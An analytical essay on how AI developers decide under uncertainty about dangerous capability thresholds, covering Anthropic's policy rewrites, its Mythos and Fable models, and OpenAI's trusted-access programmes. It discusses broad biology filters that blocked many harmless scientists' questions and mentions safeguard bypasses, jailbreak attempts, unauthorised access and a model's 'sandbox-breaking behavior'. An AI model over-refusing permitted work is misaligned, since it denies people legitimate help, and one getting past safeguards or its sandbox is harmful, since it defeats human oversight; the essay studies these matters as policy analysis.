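SaferAI and GovAI both want companies to say how much risk they would accept, so they disagree less than this dispute suggests. Most published frameworks don't give that figure. It would not be reliable enough to decide a close case, but readers could use it to tell whether a company was tolerating a risk that the public would reject. They can't tell that from a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

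## Decisions made when a capability threshold could not be settled

Without a figure for tolerable risk, companies have needed other ways to decide what to do when test results come close to a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for significantly helping people make known biological weapons. In Anthropic's trial of written attack plans, Opus 4 had scored just below the limit. The company's policy required it to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, and it decided that it could no longer show this. It therefore applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 kept ordinary safeguards.

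OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and completes tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as "High" capability in biology, although it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold, which is being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it made the same choice in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in that area.

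Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that, in its early warning tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Date | Model | Threshold in question | Company's finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Known biological weapons | Could not rule out a crossing | ASL-3 safeguards |
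| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | No definitive evidence of a crossing | Treated as High |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Critical level for CBRN weapons | Alert threshold reached | Precautionary safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Could not rule out a crossing | Treated as High |
| June to November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | CB-2 | Not crossed, though Mythos 5 was a close call | Extra limits on biology research for the public |

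More than a year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. It wrote this in the system card for Mythos 5, a far more capable model, which it again treated as if it had passed. It added that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. That is a sensible use of testers' time, but it means the public may never find out whether the models of 2025 could have helped a novice make a weapon.

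### A buffer that nobody could measure

The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy should have prevented such close calls. The company planned to repeat its tests each time effective computing power grew fourfold, so a model could grow that much between tests and still have a factor of 1.5 to spare.

To apply the buffer, testers had to know what a model with six times as much computing power could do, but a test score measures only what the present model can do. If a model completes 20 percent of the steps in a dangerous task, a sixfold increase in computing power might raise that to 30 percent or to 90 percent. The buffer would be adequate only in the first case.

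In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed little risk while models were improving fairly smoothly, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques. Leaving these out can make a model look further from a threshold than it is.

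The company then replaced the buffer with informal estimates. Seven months later, when it was about to release Opus 4, it could not say how far the model was from the threshold. It was reasonable to drop a number that nobody could calculate, but the company did not replace it with another fixed margin.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026. It had supported the mid-2025 laboratory trial in the hope of settling the question, but the trial did not settle it either.

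Anthropic explained that when a model crossed a threshold, it had expected to apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act as well. But its uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold made for what it called a "weak external case". If its experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed one, for example, the company has ample reason to add a filter. A legislator deciding whether to impose costs on a whole industry can use the same figure to argue that the model is probably harmless.

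Anthropic said it also rewrote its policy because governments had shifted their attention towards competitiveness and growth, and because one company might not be able to build the safeguards for higher thresholds alone. It cited a RAND report which found that meeting the strictest security standard for model weights, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

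This last problem was serious because the old policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a higher threshold and the safeguards did not exist, the company would have to stop. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels of safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

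Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the fixed lists of safeguards for future models. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

### The case for the rewrite

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the AI governance institute GovAI were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they write that one justification for it is that the old policy gave a company a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, if declaring it meant the company had to pause. A risk report carries no automatic penalty, so its writers can be more candid.

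Anthropic's August 2026 report gives this argument some support. The company disclosed that it had left its biology classifiers off its contractors' traffic for eleven months, and it raised its earlier estimate of the risk. It might have disclosed this under the old policy too, but doing so would have been harder if admitting inadequate safeguards had also meant withdrawing a model.

Williams and Freund see three choices that Anthropic had. It could keep its promise to pause and actually pause, which Anthropic believed would let less careful developers take the lead. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which is the option Williams and Freund prefer.

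Anthropic's old policy already contained the escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version was broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and lobbied the US government for regulation. A company relying on this clause would have had to argue that its model added little risk, and would have had a reason to argue this even if it was untrue.

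### The case against it

Critics mainly object that others had relied on the promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes a senior Anthropic researcher who rebuked a sceptic by saying that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People relied partly on that understanding when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it.

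thezvi does not think Anthropic should have kept an unworkable promise, and he says it was better to abandon it openly than to break it quietly just before a release. But he thinks that a company which makes a promise it is bound to break should pay a price for it, in the form of less trust in its next promise. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. That right is a fair answer to anyone who says that it broke its own rules. It doesn't answer the charge that its staff described the policy as something much firmer.

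In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. He also thinks that a company that needs only to convince itself will always succeed if the release matters enough. The company must report every three to six months, which is infrequent when new models arrive about every two months, but it must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

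Williams and Freund share some of these worries. They think dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in exchange. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, which weakens Anthropic's argument about the case for outside action. A company that gives up a year of sales shows much more clearly that it is worried than one that adds a filter and releases its model on time. The case for outside action may therefore have been weak partly because Anthropic's precautions had cost it little. Nobody has tried a pause, and one could still have failed to persuade anyone, particularly if rivals presented it as a sign of weakness.

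Critics were also suspicious of the timing of earlier changes. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of safeguards by the time it developed models that needed the level below. Two months later it released Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had documented the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website.

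On 14 May 2025, about a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a plausible reason in its log of changes. The threat at that level came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Even if the explanations for both changes are sound, Anthropic made them shortly before the earlier requirements would have become a burden.

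### A new definition of CB-2

The same suspicion applies to CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic redefined it on 26 May 2026, shortly before it released Mythos 5, and said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
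| How much help | Significant help with making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Enough to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, from design to deployment |
| Possible harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |

The change in the last row makes the threshold easier to reach, because many more weapons could match the harm done by COVID-19 than could far exceed it. But the change in the amount of help required makes it harder to reach, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist.

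The decision on Mythos 5 depended on how much help the model could give. Anthropic wrote that it could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", which is hard to distinguish from significant help. To conclude under the February wording that the model had not crossed the threshold, the company would have had to argue that the help was not significant, or that the resulting weapon would not be far worse than COVID-19. Under the May wording, it could reach that conclusion even if it accepted that the help was significant.

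This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the wording to get that answer. "Significantly help" is vague, and the new test describes a situation that experts can at least picture. The company also restricted the model's use in biology despite its finding. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5 under a different definition from the one it had used for Mythos Preview two months earlier, so readers can't compare the two judgements to see whether models have become more dangerous. Anthropic could have solved this by publishing its answer under both definitions.

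The new wording also has a gap. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in "a few areas", but not in most. That might be enough for a team that needed help in only one of those areas, but a team with no specialists would still fail. The definition covers both teams, so two careful testers could assume different attackers and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

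### Three judgements on Mythos models

The evidence on Mythos 5 came from several small groups. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, worked on scenarios for a biological catastrophe. In a trial on novel chemical agents, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Another test examined whether six other biologists, paired with experts in using models, could match world-leading specialists. The pairs had 16 hours to find new ways of making organisms resistant to disease.

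In a control group of three, each person's score makes up a third of the average, so one unusually able chemist could hide a large effect. Anthropic also drew on experts who tested the model's chemistry. They rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to that of a world leader, but they also found arithmetic errors, overly optimistic plans, and estimates that changed when they asked again. The company concluded that the model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

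Anthropic expressed less doubt about Mythos 5.1. It found modest gains over Mythos 5, but the model's new ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. According to the system card, two of the three chemists who rated the model's help thought it was equal to Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third scored it 0. The biologists' median score was 2, which means a meaningful saving of an expert's time. The biologists who had tested both models rated the new one the same or lower.

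A gap that wide between three chemists probably reflects differences between the chemists as much as the model's ability. They may have asked about different subjects, or one may have been much better at getting useful answers. Small panels are also likely to miss a strength that only some experts would notice. Suppose one expert in five would discover that a model could do world-class work in their field. A panel of three would have a 51 percent chance of including none of these experts (0.8³), and a panel of ten would have an 11 percent chance. Anthropic's rule for Mythos Preview required at least three top ratings. Applied to chemistry alone, that rule would require all three chemists to give Mythos 5.1 the top rating.

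Automated tests avoid differences between experts but have other limits. One test compares models with 57 people at designing RNA sequences. The people could spend two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours' use of computing tools and a budget of a million tokens. Those tokens would cost a customer about $50, and a specialist would charge several times as much for an afternoon's work. McFadyen and colleagues found that models attempting hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a larger token budget might well have raised Mythos 5.1's score too.

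Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, helped run the exercise with biologists for Mythos 5.1, and independent experts graded it. But Anthropic reported no outside review of its overall judgement on CB-2. A reviewer with access to the full transcripts could have examined, for example, why one chemist's experience was so different from the others'.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In a test of the model, 32 participants worked for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. If participants used all 16 hours, or two working days, Mythos 5.2 made them more than seven times as fast, compared with about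 four times for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

Outsiders who have examined the published evidence have so far accepted Anthropic's conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 and calls the results a modest improvement, but he complains, fairly, that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed its mind. The speed-up nearly doubled and the finding stayed the same, so feasibility presumably mattered more, but a reader can't tell whether a score of 5 or 8 out of 10 would have been enough to change the finding.

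### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

thezvi also doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in danger in advance. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures. His doubt is well founded because all three judgements rest on a short list of weaknesses, chiefly poor judgement and a lack of original ideas. A model can improve at everything else for years without replacing a top specialist, and then do so soon after those weaknesses disappear. Average ratings would rise only slightly at that point, because the model was already good at the rest of the work.

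Attackers might also overcome these weaknesses without a new model. Software that makes one copy of a model criticise another's plans, for example, could correct some of the poor judgement that Anthropic found. The company's testers try such methods too, but they have only weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as they have access to the model.

The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* recommends keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model removes for an attacker. It notes that Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 despite finding that the model had not reached CB-2, so decisions already happen in the grey area below the threshold.

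Mythos 5 would probably have reached such a warning level, since Anthropic thought it might replace experts in a few areas. The company could then have announced that one obstacle had gone, which is more informative than "not crossed". Warning levels would also show whether successive models were removing more obstacles. Each new level would add another boundary to argue about, but mistakes would matter less if each level required only a small additional response. The levels would not help much if a new model passed several of them at once.

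### When precaution is cheap

Faced with similar doubts at its two thresholds, Anthropic assumed that its models had crossed CB-1 but judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. The drawbacks of being cautious may partly explain such differences.

Suppose a model that has crossed a threshold would cause $10 billion of expected harm without extra safeguards, and that a good response would prevent nearly all of it. If the response is a set of filters that costs $100 million, it is worth adding whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 percent. If the only adequate response is a delay that costs $5 billion, the chance must be above 50 percent. A company whose experts give estimates between 10 and 70 percent can justify the filters, but it can't tell whether the delay is worthwhile. The company would also pay for the delay, while other people would suffer most of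 the harm, so it has a financial reason to favour the lower estimates.

The early precautionary decisions required little sacrifice from the companies. Anthropic says it could introduce ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and the companies released all four models in the first four rows of the table of decisions. An inexpensive safeguard can still prevent as much harm as an expensive one, and Anthropic probably built better classifiers because its policy required them. But we can learn little from these decisions about what a company would do if caution meant giving up a release.

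The restrictions on biology burdened users more. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. Many scientists with harmless questions could not use its best model, but the blocks allowed Anthropic to sell the model to everyone else. By August, Anthropic had cut the blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2 blocks about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If they are, many of the earlier blocks inconvenienced scientists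 without making anyone safer.

OpenAI provides a stronger example of a developer making sacrifices as a precaution. In August 2026, it decided to treat its forthcoming model Astra as having crossed a cybersecurity threshold. That same month, Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training. Unlike a filter on a finished model, such a pause delays future products.

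For CB-2, the hard part of precaution is security against theft. Anthropic had already extended its protections to more uses for Mythos 5, much as it promises in its policy for a model that crosses the threshold. But it also recommends in the policy that the whole industry protect such models from theft by well-resourced attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, sophisticated state would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It did not think that states were making this a priority, or that Mythos 5 was easier to obtain than other models on the market. Still, if Anthropic had treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-2, it would have had to admit that it was releasing a model it could not protect to the standard it recommends.

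## Restricting access under uncertainty

A developer that can't tell how likely people are to abuse a model can still decide who gets to use it. It can keep the model private, offer it only to vetted users (trusted access), or sell it to everyone with filters that block certain subjects. Anthropic and OpenAI between them used all three approaches in 2026. They justified the restrictions mainly by how much harm the models could do, not by an estimate of how likely that harm was.

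### Why restrict a model that may be harmless

It can make sense for a biology filter to refuse thousands of harmless questions in order to prevent one dangerous answer. Many people could die if a dangerous question gets through, whereas a student whose harmless question is blocked gets a worse answer. Anthropic gave this reason for Fable 5's broad biology filters, since it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

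A company can also undo a restriction more easily than a release. If it withholds a model for three months and finds no sign of danger, it loses three months of sales and its customers lose that time using the model. If it releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, it can switch the model off, but attackers keep whatever they have learned or stolen.

Delay may also give defenders time to prepare. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the period between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread. For cyberattacks, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving defenders abilities that the public does not have, for example by using classifiers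 that allow certain requests only from authorised researchers.

A head start helps defenders most when they can use it to make lasting repairs. Once a company has fixed a software flaw and its customers have installed the fix, attackers can't use that flaw, however good their models become. Fewer such repairs are possible in biology, since nobody can vaccinate people against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

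### How small a benefit is enough

The Covid-19 pandemic shows how far unequal losses can carry the argument. Gopinath (2022), in *A Disrupted Global Recovery*, a post for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), put the world's lost output at close to $13.8 trillion through 2024, compared with forecasts from before the pandemic. Suppose that restricting a model costs $1 billion a year, including research that users can't do. The restriction pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a similar disaster by at least:

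$1 billion / $13.8 trillion ≈ 0.00007, or 0.007 percentage points

That is one pandemic prevented every 13,800 years. Regulators call this a break-even analysis. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) describes how US agencies use it when they can't put a number on a rule's benefits.

The result depends on which losses the analyst counts. An earlier IMF forecast, which DW reported, put lost output at $22 trillion between 2020 and 2025. Neither figure includes the value of the lives lost. Gopinath puts the death toll at 5.5 million by early 2022, and US agencies valued a statistical life at about $9 million when Sunstein wrote. Applying that American figure to the whole world is debatable, but doing so shows how much counting the deaths could change the result.

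| Loss counted | Amount | Break-even cut in the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Output, later IMF estimate | $13.8 trillion | 0.007 points |
| Output, earlier IMF forecast | $22 trillion | 0.005 points |
| Output (later estimate) and deaths | $63 trillion | 0.002 points |

No trial could detect effects this small. If the chance of an epidemic is 0.17 percent a year, as Righetti's central values imply without AI, a statistician would need about five million years of records with the restriction and another five million without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a cut of 0.007 percentage points.

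The argument therefore doesn't require a prediction. This makes it useful to a careful company, but equally useful to one that wants a restriction for other reasons, because no critic can show that the true cut was 0.006 points rather than 0.008.

The harm done by restricting access is also uncertain. If a restriction delayed a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year by one month, about 83 people would die who might have lived. If each life is valued at $9 million, those deaths alone would be a loss of about $750 million. People who might have benefited from a faster discovery usually never learn of it, so a company will hear about blocked questions but not about most of these losses.

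### What could discipline the argument

Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, acknowledges that a break-even analysis can amount to little more than a hunch. He cites a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. On most assumptions, its costs were at least $200 million higher than the benefits that the transport department could express in money. The department justified the rule by citing other benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child, but did not formally analyze how large those benefits would have to be.

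He suggests looking first for an upper or lower bound on the benefit. A restriction can't remove more risk than exists. Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons, for example, ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If such an event cost as much as Covid-19, eliminating the risk would be worth $69 million a year at the lower end and about $28 billion at the upper end. A restriction that costs $1 billion a year would therefore lose money at the lower end even if it removed all the risk, but at the upper end it would only have to remove about 4 percent to cover its cost. An unprecedented weapon could do far more damage than Covid-19, which would raise both dollar values, but anyone defending the restriction would still have to say which part of the range they believe.

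A bound on the risk also limits how many restrictions this argument can justify. Fifty restrictions that each cost $1 billion a year would together have to cut the yearly risk by 0.36 percentage points to be worthwhile. The upper end of Anthropic's range is 0.2 points, so on those figures they could not all be justified.

A government can also compare two measures without knowing the exact size of the risk, as long as it knows that they reduce the risk by about the same amount. If screening orders of synthetic DNA would cost $100 million a year and reduce the risk as much as an access restriction costing $1 billion a year, the government should pay for screening before it accepts the restriction.

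When an agency has neither bounds nor comparisons, Sunstein recommends that it state what information is missing and the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs. A developer could say, for example, that a restriction is worthwhile as long as no equally capable model is available without safeguards. Outsiders can check whether that condition still holds, even though they can't observe the probability of an attack.

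Precautions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone, and an expiry date would add to the pressure to lift them. A Cato Institute study of US counterterrorism found that decision-makers seemed overly afraid of the reaction to relaxing security measures that were not cost-effective. AI companies face more pressure to relax their restrictions, because customers complain about blocked requests and can switch to a rival. They may therefore need a rule against lifting restrictions too early more than they need an expiry date.

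### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

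Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

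On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools eventually.

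Vetting becomes much harder at that scale. If each organisation lets 50 people use the model and one person in 100,000 would abuse it, the expected number of abusers is 0.1 among 200 organisations and 100 among 200,000. Restricted access had already failed once, in April, when a few contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that a public release would require highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". Seven days later, it released Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough for general use. It gave the Glasswing partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was very much due to greater confidence in the safeguards.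 The new filters may have been in their last tests when Anthropic wrote the earlier statement, but outsiders can't tell from the two statements what changed in a week. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked that in less than three months the company had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version.

In October, Anthropic replaced its short list of partners with a programme that security professionals can apply to join, with three levels of access.

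### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI had started a trusted access programme for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. It offered this model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and planned to expand the wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

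OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the approach would let organisations such as local water utilities use advanced tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

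OpenAI's approach is fairer to small defenders than a list of chosen partners, but it relies more on identity checks, which are weak evidence of what someone intends to do. These checks can deter people who fear being caught, but they do little against a foreign intelligence officer with a convincing job at a security company. OpenAI also monitors how people use the models and has warned that it might limit access for customers who don't let it keep their data.

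Account theft is another weakness. One attacker used a stolen key to Anthropic's models for three weeks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) addressed this kind of danger by requiring that, from June, individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models use stronger protection against phishing. OpenAI meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more willing to help than the public GPT-5.5, but not much more capable, so restricting it offers little protection if an attacker can get past the public model's safeguards. The same is true of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not of Mythos Preview, which had no public version to jailbreak.

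OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model introduced on 16 April that helps scientists analyse data, plan experiments and search for drugs. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) notes that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used in training AI. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), only business customers in the United States could apply at first. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in secure systems.

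On 11 September, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. The announcement doesn't mention what OpenAI had learned about misuse during the five months of limited access. If nothing had gone wrong, that would be mildly reassuring about the customers it had vetted, but it would be little evidence about the people it had turned away.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government intervened. Anthropic had launched it on 9 June with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic said at the launch that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short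 test.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the cyber safeguards. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

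Anthropic objected to the order from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It added that no frontier developer could release a new model under that standard. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's evidence that the bypass was minor. The most serious result was code demonstrating how to exploit one software flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested produced the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7.

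This is a strong argument that the bypass added little marginal risk. Techzine, which is otherwise critical of Anthropic, agreed that it was minor at most. But officials could have replied with the developers' own reasoning about unequal losses. People who found a minor way past the filters might soon find a more serious one, and a few weeks without the model would do far less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. Anthropic would have found this argument as hard to refute as its own customers do, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so it's unclear whether officials reasoned this way.

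Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time, though by Anthropic's account the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. It is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Such scores could help a government explain why one jailbreak justifies a recall and another doesn't. The government would still have to decide what a minor jailbreak implies about the ones nobody has found.

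The biology filters changed for a different reason. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help and models had become better at real scientific work. It chose very broad filters because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. It narrowed them on 7 August, after revising the classifier's rules with advice from experts. It argued that it could now tell everyday questions from risky ones, not that attackers had become less likely. The narrower filters, it argued, would block fewer everyday questions without giving up much protection.

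### Blocked researchers and privileged firms

Filters that interrupt fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average can still interrupt a few people far more often. If biologists accounted for 3 percent of sessions and the filters interrupted all of those sessions, the average could still be below 5 percent. Even after the August change, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

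Better filters can solve only part of this problem, because some legitimate research is dangerous in itself. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic now offers life scientists a verification programme with more permissive safeguards. Trusted access is a reasonable answer for a pharmaceutical company that can document its security, but it is less useful to a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory without a compliance department.

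Restricted access can also strengthen companies that are already powerful. Most of the named Glasswing partners are among the world's largest technology firms, and they could repair their products with a tool that smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic replies that these firms' software makes up a very large share of what attackers can target, so repairing it protects many other people. That justifies giving such firms early access to find security flaws, but not to do other work before their competitors can. Access should therefore depend on the task as well as the customer.

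Restricting access can also put countries at a disadvantage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders will need both access to and independent control of the same abilities that justify restricting frontier models. It recommends that developers prioritize national security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries. Access alone may not satisfy them. When Fable 5 was withdrawn, a foreign hospital that relied on it to check its software would have lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington.

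### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Some might release them without adequate safeguards. Techzine expects freely downloadable models of this class within a few years and thinks trying to stop their spread is futile. Bernardi and colleagues argue more moderately that controlling the spread of an ability becomes less feasible as more developers acquire it.

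A restriction can stop being worth its cost once attackers have alternatives. Suppose an unrestricted model would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster like Covid-19, and restricting it would cost $1 billion a year. To break even, the restriction would have to cut that chance by 0.007 points. It would easily do so if it stopped every attacker, but if 95 percent of them could switch to an equally good model, it would cut the chance by only 0.005 points.

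Supporters can accept all this and still defend a temporary restriction. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using adaptation buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent dangerous abilities from spreading. A restriction is then only as useful as what defenders achieve while it lasts. By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and fixing them had become the bottleneck. If the partners could fix 500 a month, a six-month delay would leave 7,000 of those 10,000 open. Doubling the repair rate would fix as many flaws as doubling the delay, without restricting access any further.

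### Warnings as publicity

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable the model is. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* mocked the expansion of access, noting that the company had just announced plans to sell shares to the public. Techzine suggests that Anthropic tried to use fear to build hype, and that this backfired when the government took the warnings seriously. Some researchers had made the same accusation about GPT-2.

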